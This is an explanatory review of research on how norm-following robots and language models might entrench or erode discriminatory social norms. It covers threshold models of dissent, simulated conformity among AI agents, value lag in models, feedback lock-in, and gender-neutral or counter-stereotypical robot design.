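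The experiment also concerned a norm that hardly anyone disputes, and it asked for participants' own judgment instead of their beliefs about other people. It therefore can't supply a value for $w$. It is still relevant to discrimination because a machine could weaken a norm of equal treatment in the same way. A manager might tell an office robot to have one of the women take the minutes, and the robot might ask whether to choose Anna or Maria. A bystander who was unsure whether the custom was still acceptable would have heard both the manager and the robot treat it as normal. Jackson and Williams expected that a tactful refusal could instead strengthen the norm that the order violated, but they had not yet tested this.

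Researchers could measure $w$ directly by asking people what share of their colleagues approve of a norm, before and after they work with robots that follow it. In the office of 20, if $p$ is the new estimate, the formula gives

$$w = \frac{20p - 12}{5(1 - p)}$$

An increase from 60% to 62% would mean people count each robot as about a fifth of a person. Researchers would also need a comparison group whose robots don't follow the norm.

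### Could a machine correct the error?

A machine could also tell people what others really think. The Saudi experiments needed only one accurate number, which a chatbot or an office robot could easily provide. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?* (2025) describes two studies in which Americans played the guessing game two truths and a lie. Those whose game included real poll results about support for diversity became more favourable towards it than those who saw unrelated facts. Nobody had to risk embarrassment by raising the subject, and a machine could spare people that risk too.

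The machine would need accurate information about people's private opinions, which is harder to get than to pass on. A language model learns mostly from what people have written, much of it in public, where those who wrongly think they are outnumbered have reason to keep quiet or pretend to agree. If it estimated opinion from such text, it could repeat the error it was supposed to correct and present the result as a fact about the community. A model that looked up an anonymous poll would be much more reliable, but for a single office, somebody would first have to run the poll.

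Accurate figures don't always change much. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested such a correction with 3,653 adults in 11 countries. It had little effect on most outcomes, although people became slightly more willing to express their views. The Saudi men had been avoiding a specific choice because of what their neighbours might think. People who already act on their own opinion, or whose main obstacle is cost, have less reason to respond to learning what others think.

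In four of the countries, however, the same study found that people overestimated how many others thought climate change was mainly caused by humans, by as much as 17 percentage points in China. If people in a workplace similarly overestimated their colleagues' support for equal treatment, a machine that reported opinion accurately would reveal that prejudice was more common than they had thought. Some might then feel freer to express their own. Correcting pluralistic ignorance helps the victims of an unfair norm only where most people already reject that norm.

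Reporting private opinion is also difficult in small groups. A report that 15 of 20 employees privately dislike a custom protects everyone who dislikes it. If 19 of 20 support it, the one dissenter learns from the report that they really are alone, and the others may start guessing who it is. A company could avoid this by having the machine publish a figure only when dissent is widespread, but employees who knew of that policy would soon learn to treat a missing figure as a sign that dissent was not widespread.

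## Can norm-following machines discourage dissent and slow change?

Even when people know a norm is unpopular, many wait for someone else to break it first. A norm entrepreneur is a person who openly breaks or challenges a norm and so shows others that they may do the same. Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg, for example, wore casual clothes to work when companies still expected office staff to dress formally, and they probably helped end that expectation.

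*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes norm change as accelerating, because each person who drops a norm makes it easier for the next person to do so. Past a tipping point, the change continues until almost everyone has made it. In a 2018 experiment by Centola and colleagues, groups of people settled on a name in a naming game, and the researchers then added bots that always used a different name. The bots made up 15% to 35% of each group, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). Very few people switched to the new name in groups with less than 25% bots, but above roughly that share, whole groups switched.

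Those bots pushed for change. A norm-following machine keeps to the established rule, so it might hold a group below its tipping point.

### Early dissent looks like rule-breaking

"The Seven Troubles with Norm-Compliant Robots" lists outdated norms as one of the seven. They are hard for a machine to avoid because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are merely breaking it. Thirty years ago, someone who met a manager in a T-shirt would have thought the manager had misjudged the occasion.

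Suppose two people in an office stop asking women to take the minutes, and a robot that chairs meetings detects this. If the robot treats them as rule-breakers and keeps asking women, it makes the custom look more widely accepted than it is and may discourage others from following their example. But if it drops the custom at once, it may be acting on the habits of two people who aren't typical of the office.

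Dropping this custom too early would hurt nobody, but the robot might use the same procedure for all its norms, including one against racist jokes. If two people began telling such jokes, a robot that updated quickly could conclude that the norm was fading and stop observing it. A machine that quickly gives up unfair norms may give up norms that protect people from unfairness just as quickly.

The right speed depends on what is at stake. It makes sense to drop a norm early if

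$$pK > (1-p)D$$

where $p$ is the probability that the dissent will spread, $K$ is the harm of keeping a norm that people are abandoning, and $D$ is the harm of dropping one that they still want. If $K$ is nine times as large as $D$, as it might be for the minutes, the robot should switch once $p$ exceeds 10%. If $D$ is nine times as large as $K$, as it might be for the jokes, it should wait until $p$ exceeds 90%. Counting violations gives the robot some information about $p$ but none about $K$ or $D$, so it can't tell from people's conduct alone which norms to drop quickly.

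Sometimes a norm changes with no early dissenters to count. Europeans largely stopped shaking hands within a few weeks in 2020 because of COVID-19. A robot trained on their behaviour up to that January would have had no basis for predicting the change and would have kept offering handshakes.

### Ten people and two machines

Whether a lone dissenter starts a change depends on who else is present. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the share of a group that must act before that person will. He imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot even if nobody else does, another will riot after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, nobody follows the first.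 The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would probably describe one as radical and the other as law-abiding.

The model can also illustrate how machines might affect dissent. Imagine ten colleagues who follow an unfair custom. One will refuse to follow it even if nobody else does. Of the other nine, one will refuse once 10% of the visible group has refused, another once 20% has, and so on up to 90%. The first refusal makes 10%, which is enough for the second person to refuse. That makes 20%, which is enough for the third, and so on until all ten refuse.

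If two machines that always follow the custom join the group, the first person to refuse is only 1 of 12 members, or 8.3%. The person who needs to see 10% refuse doesn't join in, and neither does anyone else. The change stops at one person, even though nobody likes the custom any more than before.

The table shows how many of the ten end up refusing if their thresholds are higher or lower.

| Thresholds | No machines | Two machines |
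|---|---|---|
| A fifth higher (0%, 12%, 24% and so on) | 1 | 1 |
| As in the example (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) | 10 | 1 |
| A fifth lower (0%, 8%, 16% and so on) | 10 | 10 |

The machines matter only when the group is close to its tipping point. With higher thresholds, nobody joins the first dissenter even without the machines. With lower ones, one refusal in 12 (8.3%) is enough for the second person to join, two are enough for the third, and the change continues to completion despite the machines.

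How wide that zone is depends on how much weight people give the machines. If $s$ is the factor by which all the thresholds shrink or grow, and each machine again counts as a fraction $w$ of a person, everyone ends up refusing as long as

$$s \le \frac{10}{10 + 2w}$$

With $w = 1$, dissent would spread if thresholds were a sixth lower than in the example. With $w = 0.5$, they would need to be only about a tenth lower. In the example, dissent only just spreads without machines, so even machines that people barely noticed would stop the change. The example therefore makes machines look more powerful than they would usually be.

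Friendships can partly offset the machines' effect. Granovetter also considered people who are influenced twice as much by friends as by strangers. If the person who needs 10% to refuse before joining is a friend of the first dissenter, that refusal counts as 2 in 13, or 15%, and the friend joins in. The change then stops at two people, unless the next person is also friends with one of them.

It is very hard to tell from outside whether a group is near its tipping point. Granovetter calculated what happens in a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2 percentage points, but nearly everyone does if it is slightly larger. A company could therefore survey its staff and accurately measure their average willingness to speak up, yet still not know whether its robots would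 make any difference.

The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that people see what everyone else does and that their thresholds stay fixed. Robots that scolded people for breaking a norm could raise those thresholds, and so have more influence than you would expect from their number, while robots that people found ridiculous might lower them.

### Would AI agents join a dissenter?

Machines don't necessarily stay silent when a person dissents. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) simulated pluralistic ignorance in groups of AI agents discussing a policy.

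YS wrote 100 scenarios with the help of a language model, on subjects such as overwork, paternity leave, diversity programmes and wedding spending. Each group had 20 agents, all run by the same model. The prompts gave 16 of them reasons to oppose the policy and four of them reasons to support it. The agents stated the views they had been given when asked privately. They then held two rounds of group discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. Next, a norm entrepreneur admitted to serious concerns and asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" Two more rounds followed, with ten speakers in each.

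YS counted a cascade whenever the share of opponents who publicly opposed the policy rose by more than 30 percentage points after this intervention. The table gives the results for the eight models. "Conformed" means the share of private opponents whose public remarks did not oppose the policy.

| Model | Conformed | Conformed without prompts to fit in | Scenarios with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
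| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

For seven of the models, the dissenter set off a cascade in at most 26% of scenarios. GPT-4o was the exception, at 48%. A group of people that included a few agents like Kimi-K2.7 would be in much the same position as the ten colleagues with their two machines.

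In the original prompts, YS told opponents that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to support the policy, so much of their conformity may have been obedience to instructions. When YS removed both statements (third column), conformity fell sharply for Llama, hardly changed for Kimi and rose for DeepSeek, but it stayed above half for every model. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the discussion itself. That may be too strong, because the scenarios also described who had endorsed the policy, in terms meant to make dissent seem risky.

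YS scored the remarks by searching for keywords such as "harmful" and "makes sense". The keyword scores agreed with human judges in 82% of cases, and on average they showed less conformity than the judges found. But a remark with none of the keywords counted as conformity, so an agent that changed the subject got the same score as one that praised the policy.

In another test, the norm entrepreneur gave the group better evidence that others shared its concerns. When it mentioned private conversations with several people who agreed, cascades became more common, occurring in 64% of GPT-4o's scenarios and 47% of Llama's. When it instead reported an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the policy, cascades occurred in 25% of GPT-4o's scenarios and 36% of Llama's. Kimi's agents never produced a cascade. The Saudi men, by contrast, did respond to a number when they learned their neighbours'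 true opinions, which is one reason not to treat these agents as stand-ins for people.

YS argues that the simulated norms are more stable than real ones, and cites the fall of the Berlin Wall and the #MeToo movement as examples of sudden change among humans. But people remember those cases because dissent succeeded, while many lone dissenters fail and go unrecorded. The simulation also had no human participants, so nobody knows how often people would have spoken up in the same scenarios.

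Results also vary greatly between models in other simulations of this kind. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the committed minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% of the group for one version of Llama to 67% for another. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations an "emerging but still unreliable methodology". These simulations are better evidence of how AI agents treat a dissenter than of how people do.

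### Mixed groups of people and agents

Researchers have to put people and machines in the same group to learn how machines affect people's norms. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), using a task unrelated to morals. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape. After each round, they saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Human groups gradually agreed on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit.

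When agents made up an eighth of the group, agreement at the end was 8% stronger than in an all-human group. It was 23% weaker when they made up a third and 14.5% weaker when they made up half. At three-quarters, the group agreed strongly again, but on the agents' way of describing things, which was to list triangles and squares. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, then gradually gave in as more of the group used it.

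Chen and colleagues also instructed agents in one condition to stick to their own wording, much as a machine with a fixed norm catalogue would. When these stubborn agents made up a third of the group, agreement was about 10% weaker than with ordinary agents, but the stubborn agents had more than twice as much influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the words.

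This experiment supports the idea that a minority of inflexible machines can disrupt a group's progress towards a shared convention. But the participants started with no convention and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. An employee who refuses to follow an unfair custom may risk a promotion, and their colleagues' opinions matter more to them than a stranger's description of a shape.

### Old text, old norms

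A machine that learned its norms from old text can also slow change, even if it never interacts with a dissenter. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, called this risk "value-lock". Social movements create new language and new norms, but a language model learns from text that people wrote before its training ended. Their example was Black Lives Matter, which led Wikipedia's editors to cover shootings of Black people more fully and to revise articles about past ones. A model trained on the earlier articles would have missed these changes, and a movement that attracts little press coverage may hardly appear in the training text.

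The effect may matter most where a model helps to judge people. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) considers language models as a guide to what ordinary people find reasonable, a standard courts use in cases such as negligence. It warns of a "democratic lag", in which the model represents a past majority instead of the present one. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of remote work, which many employers thought unprofessional before the pandemic. A model trained mainly on older text might still rate people lower for working from home. This would most harm those who work from home because of a disability or small children.

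In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) measured the lag in four recent models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8). They asked each model to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten World Values Survey questions, on topics such as national pride and the qualities children should learn. They compared the estimates with up to four rounds of real answers, collected between about 1999 and 2023.

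When the question didn't mention a year, the models' estimates best matched a survey that was, on average, 4.5 (Gemini) to 7 (Claude) years older than the country's latest one. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured 45% to 68% of the movement. Naming the year of the latest survey hardly improved the estimates.

The lag in years is probably an overestimate, because the method could detect when a model was behind but not when it was ahead. If a model's estimate was too modern, the latest survey was still the closest match, so the lag was recorded as zero and could not offset errors in the other direction. One of the survey's two scales runs from a concern with security to "self-expression" and covers tolerance and gender equality. Three of the four models erred in the modern direction on this scale, placing countries closer to self-expression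 than the people surveyed had.

An outdated model is therefore not always more prejudiced. It may describe some of a country's values as they were several years ago and others as more liberal than they have ever been. Values had also clearly reversed direction in six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, and the models reproduced the reversal properly in only 4 of 24 cases. If prejudice had grown in a country, a model that reflected its older values could be fairer than the people living there now.

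### How reliance on machines could freeze a norm

An old norm in a machine does damage mainly when people defer to the machine. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that people will often leave moral decisions to machines because it saves effort and worry. Developers have commercial reasons to build machines that agree with most users, so the advice will tend to match current norms. People who rely on this advice become harder for reformers to persuade, since the arguments, examples and personal sacrifices that have changed minds in the past don't affect a machine.

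Kenward and Sinclair compare this with English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants survived long after the relationship had changed, partly because lawyers based newer rules on them. A company could end up in a similar position if its scheduling, hiring and training software all depended on one old list of norms. They add that people often profess fairer values than they act on. A machine that recommends the usual behaviour would give people an excuse not to notice the difference.

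The argument is plausible, but it draws on research about autopilots, institutions and human psychology, not on observations of people who took moral advice from machines for years. It also applies mainly to people who would otherwise have listened to a reformer. Someone whose friends and family all support an unfair norm may first hear an objection to it from a chatbot.

### Feedback between models and their users

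Developers can retrain a model on newer text to keep it up to date, but some of that text comes from people whom the previous model influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could make a population settle on a false belief and stay there. For example, a user might tell an assistant that most people expect women to take the minutes. The developer trains the next version on many such conversations, and it describes the expectation as common. The user takes this as independent confirmation, even though it comes partly from their own earlier statement, and repeats the claim more confidently in later conversations.

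In their mathematical model, $N - 1$ people try to estimate some quantity, and each also consults one AI system that learns from all of them. The group ends up certain of a wrong answer if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people, the product passes 1 as soon as both weights exceed 0.1, so even modest trust is enough. The model was designed for questions with a correct answer. That doesn't cover whether women ought to take the minutes, but it does cover how many colleagues think so, and those beliefs are what hold a social norm in place.

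The result depends on people never realizing that the AI is repeating their own views. People in the model also don't talk to one another, so they can't learn that others disagree. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge would work against lock-in.

They also ran a simulation that, like YS's, had no human participants. In it, 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarized the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, the agents began with varied views and converged near one extreme.

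Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, measuring how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts, though some other measures showed no clear change at one of these replacements.

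The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have brought different tasks to the new versions. People can also ask about fewer moral topics while their opinions remain as varied as before, and the data don't show whether anyone's views of women, minorities or older people changed. Even a real loss of variety could be good or bad, since a population can converge on equal treatment or on prejudice.

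### Machines that speed up change

Machines may also speed up changes in norms. The threshold example works in reverse if the two machines refuse to follow the unfair custom. Suppose the boldest of the ten colleagues now needs to see 10% of the group refuse before joining in, so that without machines nobody would start. The machines make up 2 of the 12, or 17%, so the two people with thresholds of 10% join them. That makes four of the 12, which is enough for the next two, and eventually all ten colleagues refuse.

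A manufacturer could make such a change in thousands of workplaces at once with a software update, whereas human norm entrepreneurs have to persuade people group by group. This would have been useful in 2020, when robots could have stopped offering handshakes as soon as health agencies advised against them. But it would be dangerous if the manufacturer were careless or prejudiced, because an update could just as easily make robots stop following a norm of equal treatment.

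Machines can change social norms without anyone intending it. Early voice assistants understood blunt commands better than polite requests, and some researchers report that regular users began to speak more bluntly to people too. In a 2019 survey by the British firm YouGov, more than half of voice assistant users said they were rude to their assistants. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a proposed mechanism called "norm leakage", in which habits from conversations with AI carry over into conversations with people. If the assistants have women's voices, the habit could affect women more than men, but the survey covered only rudeness to machines.

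Kenward and Sinclair expect people to resent a machine whose values are more progressive than their own, because people tend to discount outsiders' views and dislike anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground. Advice from such people sometimes even strengthens the opinion it opposes. Kenward and Sinclair knew of no research that had tested whether people react this way to moral advice from machines. They also question what right engineers have to choose which social reforms a machine should promote, since prevailing norms at least have some democratic support.

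## Does it help to build machines that avoid or break the stereotype?

Designers who don't want a machine to repeat a stereotype about gender or race have three main options. They can remove the cues that suggest a gender or race, let users choose the cues, or give the machine a look, role or behavior that contradicts the stereotype, which is called counter-stereotypical design. Removing the cues can stop a machine from repeating a stereotype. Supporters of counter-stereotypical design hope it will also weaken the stereotypes people hold.

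### Machines without a gender

Gender is easiest to avoid in machines that don't look human. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Hipólito, Winkle and Lie, 2023) reports a survey in which people judged pictures of 251 robots and saw 46% as gender neutral, 39% as masculine and 15% as feminine. Robots seemed less neutral the more human they looked, and people were more likely to see a gender in robots with facial features. Humanoid robots such as Pepper and Furhat will therefore be hard to make neutral.

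*Social Robotics as Moral Education?* (Fossa, 2022) explains why people so readily assign a gender to robots. When people know little about someone, they use visible traits such as gender to guess at hidden ones such as competence or kindness, and they do the same with robots.

A designer who can't remove every gender cue can mix masculine and feminine ones instead. The makers of a "genderless" voice called Q placed its pitch where the typical ranges of men's and women's voices overlap, between about 140 and 180 hertz. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) describes a test of Q with 4,600 non-binary people in Denmark, Britain and Venezuela. About half couldn't tell the voice's gender, and the other half heard it as male or female.

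Pitch is only one clue to a voice's gender. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) presents a method that also blends men's and women's speaking styles. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), researchers raised the pitch of a masculine computer voice by two semitones, or about 12%, and checked what names people gave it. Two-thirds of the names were gender-ambiguous. This was the most ambiguous voice the researchers had tried, but people still often heard a man or a woman.

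Ambiguous voices seem to make people less likely to assign a gender to a robot, according to research that Reina and colleagues cite. But some users find neutral chatbots impersonal. A non-binary voice called Sam appealed more to non-binary people than to others, who may at first find such voices "strange" or "unintelligent".

Reina and colleagues showed nine computer-generated faces (three masculine, three feminine and three neutral) to 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people, who rated each face's personality and how much they would like to interact with it. The researchers expected people to attribute more agency to the masculine faces and more warmth to the feminine ones, and to stereotype the neutral ones less. But the faces' gender alone made no significant difference. Since the masculine and feminine faces didn't trigger the expected stereotypes, the study doesn't show that neutral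 faces prevent them. Non-binary participants, whom the researchers had expected to favour the neutral faces, rated all three kinds lower than men and women did.

These faces differed only subtly, while the robot Flobi's hair and lips were enough to trigger stereotypes in Eyssel and Hegel's experiment. Neutral design may therefore help most when it replaces strongly gendered features, such as long hair or a pink scarf.

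Designs that look neutral to their makers can also favour one group. Reina and colleagues cite critics who argue that supposedly neutral machines often turn out masculine, much as Sparrow argues that people see white plastic robots as White. A colour such as teal may avoid the problem with race, but He and colleagues did not test whether a teal robot on a building site changes what anyone expects of construction workers. Such a robot might well leave those expectations unchanged, since people would not see it as a member of any racial group doing the job.

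### Letting users choose

If users can set a machine's voice and appearance, the company doesn't have to choose one gender for everyone. Reina and colleagues recommend customizable avatars, and Hipólito and colleagues suggest voices with a non-binary setting, but neither team tested whether giving users these choices reduces stereotyping.

Letting users choose a machine's voice could help even if they are biased. Suppose a company has sold a million assistants, all with a woman's voice, and then lets the owners choose. If 70% keep the woman's voice, the other 300,000 assistants would sound different, and people would no longer hear a woman's voice every time they gave a machine an order.

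But an even balance overall can hide a stereotyped pattern. If hotels chose women's voices for 1,000 receptionist robots and men's voices for 1,000 robot guards, half of the robots would sound female, yet every one would match the stereotype for its job. Participants in the study by He and colleagues made this kind of choice when they preferred light-coloured robots for tutoring. A company that offers a choice would need to check the results for each job.

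Choice also works better for a personal assistant than for a shared robot. A hospital manager may choose a robot's voice for hundreds of patients and nurses, regardless of their preferences.

### A robot that answers back

UNESCO's criticism of obliging female assistants inspired a test of counter-stereotypical design. For *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), Winkle, Melsión and colleagues showed videos to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 from a Swedish school. In the videos, a robot head called Sara, with a woman's face and voice, encourages a young man and a young woman to study robotics. It says it would especially like to work with girls, because the future is "too important to be left to men". The young man then insults the robot. In the version for pupils aged 13 to 15, he also says that girls should be in the kitchen.

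The researchers randomly assigned the pupils to one of three endings:

- The robot refused to engage and said only that it would not respond, as Siri did to some insults at the time.
- The robot gave a reason, saying that mixed teams make better robots.
- The robot counterattacked by calling the young man an idiot (or "stupid", for younger pupils) and saying that it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

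Girls found the robot most credible when it gave a reason and least credible when it refused to engage, whether they were rating its expertise, trustworthiness or goodwill. Based on the published statistics, the ending accounted for about 5% to 8% of the variation in girls' ratings, a moderate effect. It made no significant difference to boys' ratings.

The evidence that the robot changed pupils' own bias is weaker. Before and after the video, pupils rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed that girls find computer science and robots harder to understand than boys do. Among the 41 boys who heard the robot give a reason, the average fell from 1.66 to 1.41, about a fifth of a standard deviation (p = 0.023). But Winkle and colleagues asked six groups of pupils four questions each, which makes 24 before-and-after comparisons. About one of these would look significant by chance, and the researchers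 report no correction for this.

After the counterattack, girls agreed more strongly that it is important to encourage girls to study computer science and robotics, but their own interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00. Interest fell at least slightly in every group, even though the robot was meant to attract students. Winkle and colleagues suspect that many pupils were bored.

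### The replication with adults

In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with 225 adults at universities in the United States (66), Sweden (82) and Japan (77). Participants again found the robot more credible when it gave a reason than when it refused to engage. The Bayes factor was 7.9, meaning the data were 7.9 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. This is fairly strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't measure the size of that difference. The effect did not appear to depend on participants' country or gender.

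The evidence on the counterattack was inconclusive, but the paper's discussion states that the robot was significantly more credible when it gave a reason than when it counterattacked.

Participants' bias changed by a trivial amount at most in all three countries. Winkle and colleagues suggest that adults may change their minds more slowly than children. The change among the Swedish boys may also have been due to chance.

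Neither experiment included a male robot, so this research is weak evidence that robots gain credibility by breaking gender norms, although it is sometimes cited for that claim. A calm reason may simply sound more credible than a refusal to answer, whatever the speaker's gender.

Hipólito and colleagues discuss a later experiment that did compare male and female robots. In it, 400 people recruited online watched a robot talk with a sceptic about either the shortage of women in science or the shortage of fathers taking parental leave. The robot always replied with sympathy and reasons. Its gender did not affect viewers' first impressions. After the argument, viewers found the female robot slightly less credible when it had defended women in science, though this result was borderline statistically significant. They also expected male robots to have more impact on society. Again, viewers' own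 bias did not change.

If viewers listen more to a male robot advocating for women in science because they take men more seriously, a designer who chooses one for its greater impact is relying on the bias the robot is meant to fight. The robot's gender explained only about 2% of the variation in expected impact, so a designer who prefers a female robot loses little impact.

Robots that set an example may have more effect than robots that argue, but the evidence from Song-Nichols and Young's cartoon and the debate-moderating robot that favoured women is weak. The debate robot treated men unfairly, but a robot can break a stereotype without treating anyone unfairly, for example by repairing lifts and speaking with a woman's voice.

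Kiritchenko, whose own experiment appears below, and her co-authors cite mixed results from studies of human role models who break stereotypes. In one study, young women became more likely to apply for technical jobs after seeing such role models, but young men did not become more likely to apply for healthcare jobs. In another, women saw themselves less as leaders and became less interested in traditionally masculine jobs after reading biographies of people in roles untypical of their gender, such as a female surgeon.

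### How sharply may a robot rebuke someone?

A robot that answers abuse also needs the right tone. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 people online videos of a man who makes an improper request to a robot while his teammate is out of the room: to tamper with a payment code, help him cheat, join in bullying or play a prank. The robot objects in one of four styles. The table gives participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

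| Style of reply | Harshness | Likely effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal, with deference to rules | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Friendly and informal | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hints | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants expected the formal reply to work about as well as the blunt one and found it the most polite and appropriate. Hints did worst, and some participants couldn't tell whether the robot had said yes or no. On average, participants thought even the blunt reply was slightly more polite than the request deserved, so robots may have some room to be firmer.

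None of Riley's requests was sexist, and the robot had a mechanical-looking face and a voice called Matthew. People might accept less bluntness from a female robot, as the men in Jackson and colleagues' experiment did.

The preferred tone also varies between countries. In the 2022 replication, Winkle and colleagues asked how the robot should respond to abuse and offered four types of answer, none of which gave a reason. Showing understanding without apologizing was the most popular in all three countries. About a quarter of the Japanese participants wanted an apology, but none of the American or Swedish women did. Counterattacks came second in the United States and Sweden and last in Japan.

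A female robot that apologizes when insulted could suggest that women should put up with abuse. But Winkle and colleagues cite Korean research in which sympathetic and usually apologetic replies made abusive users feel the most guilt. So the best reply to an abusive user may still be bad for people who overhear it.

### Do messages that seem effective reduce bias?

Researchers who study robots often measure credibility because credible speakers tend to be more persuasive. But people can find a message convincing and still keep their stereotypes. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this with written messages instead of robots.

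The researchers randomly assigned 1,247 American adults to four groups, each of which read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. A control group read only about neutral topics such as hiking. In the other three groups, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype, such as the claim that women are bad at science. One of these groups saw bland replies to the stereotypes, another saw replies saying that people of any gender can have the trait, and the third saw replies with facts, such as women's share of science degrees. ChatGPT had written the replies, and participants in an earlier study had judged both kinds of counter-message potentially effective.

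Participants rated the effectiveness of the two kinds of messages at 63 and 64 out of 100, but neither kind significantly reduced bias compared with the control group. The study measured bias with direct questions about participants' opinions and with an implicit association test of how strongly they linked women with family and men with careers. Participants' effectiveness ratings had almost no correlation with their scores on the implicit test (−0.02).

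With roughly 300 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, but could have missed a much smaller one. Participants also read only five counter-messages, once. A robot that someone meets every day could have more influence or become easier to ignore.

Kiritchenko and colleagues draw attention to differences between age groups. After reading the facts, people over 35 showed less implicit bias than the control group (p = 0.01), while younger women showed more (p = 0.09). They call the result for younger women statistically significant, along with others at p = 0.08, although the usual threshold is 0.05. They also divided participants by gender, age and both together, which gives eight subgroups and 24 comparisons with the control group, and they report no correction for multiple comparisons. The results are a reason to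 test younger women separately in future, but they don't establish that facts about women's achievements make younger women more biased.

The implicit test also gave a puzzling result in the control group, where women showed more implicit bias than men even though men agreed more with openly sexist statements. The two measures were unrelated within either gender, so a counter-message could change one without changing the other. The experiment didn't measure what participants thought other people believed, so it doesn't show whether the replies could correct pluralistic ignorance. A reader might keep a stereotype but learn from the replies that others object to it.

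### Should robots teach people morals?

Fossa argues that if people's expectations of one another carry over to robots, their experiences with robots could also affect what they expect of one another. A robot that fits a sexist expectation might then strengthen it, and one that contradicts the expectation might make users notice and question it. Anyone who accepts the first possibility but rejects the second outright would need to explain why.

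However, the two effects may not be equally strong. A female robot secretary fits a pattern that people already know, but people may dismiss a female robot surgeon as an exception. People may also learn less from a robot's good example than from a person's. In a Japanese experiment that Winkle and colleagues cite, people were less inclined to litter after watching a human pick up litter, but watching a robot do it made them feel less guilty about littering.

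Feminist designers reply that a company influences people whichever design it chooses. Hipólito and colleagues argue that design always reflects its makers' values, so designers should ask which norms a robot promotes and which it should challenge. On this view, a robot with a woman's voice that responds meekly to insults also promotes a norm without users' consent.

Feminist designers don't all favour the same design. Winkle and colleagues acknowledge that their female robot goes against UNESCO's advice to avoid gendered machines. Hipólito and colleagues recommend gender-neutral designs in their guidelines, but also ask why designers shouldn't use familiar gender cues to break norms. Designers can combine these suggestions by removing gender where they can and using it against the stereotype where people will perceive a gender anyway.

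Critics of robots as moral teachers raise several objections.

A company allowed to use robots to change people's beliefs about women could use the same methods for propaganda. Fossa suggests limiting such designs to countering widely condemned forms of discrimination, and making their purpose clear to users. Transparency is easier for a robot that argues than for one that relies on its looks or voice. The young man in Winkle and colleagues' video can dispute the robot's claim that mixed teams make better robots, but users may not notice that a voice is meant to influence them. The arguments also have to be true. Kiritchenko and colleagues did not check the facts in ChatGPT's replies, which would be a serious omission in a product that corrects people.

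Robots that try to improve their users' morals may be paternalistic, failing to respect users' freedom to make up their own minds. Fossa replies that this charge is weaker when the public broadly agrees that a bias is wrong and has helped to decide what the robots should do. Mill's objection to paternalism also doesn't apply when the robot is protecting someone else from harm, as when it objects to a man insulting a female colleague. This defence doesn't cover a robot that lectures someone about opinions they have kept to themselves.

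People may resent a machine's attempt to correct them and become more attached to the stereotype, as Kenward and Sinclair fear. Girls' interest in robotics fell after the robot's counterattack, which shows that a harsh reply can put off the people it is supposed to support. Giving a reason seems safer, since it raised the robot's credibility with girls without lowering it with boys. But the people a designer most wants to reach may be the least receptive. In Kiritchenko and colleagues' experiment, participants who agreed more with sexist statements enjoyed the counter-messages less and thought them less effective.

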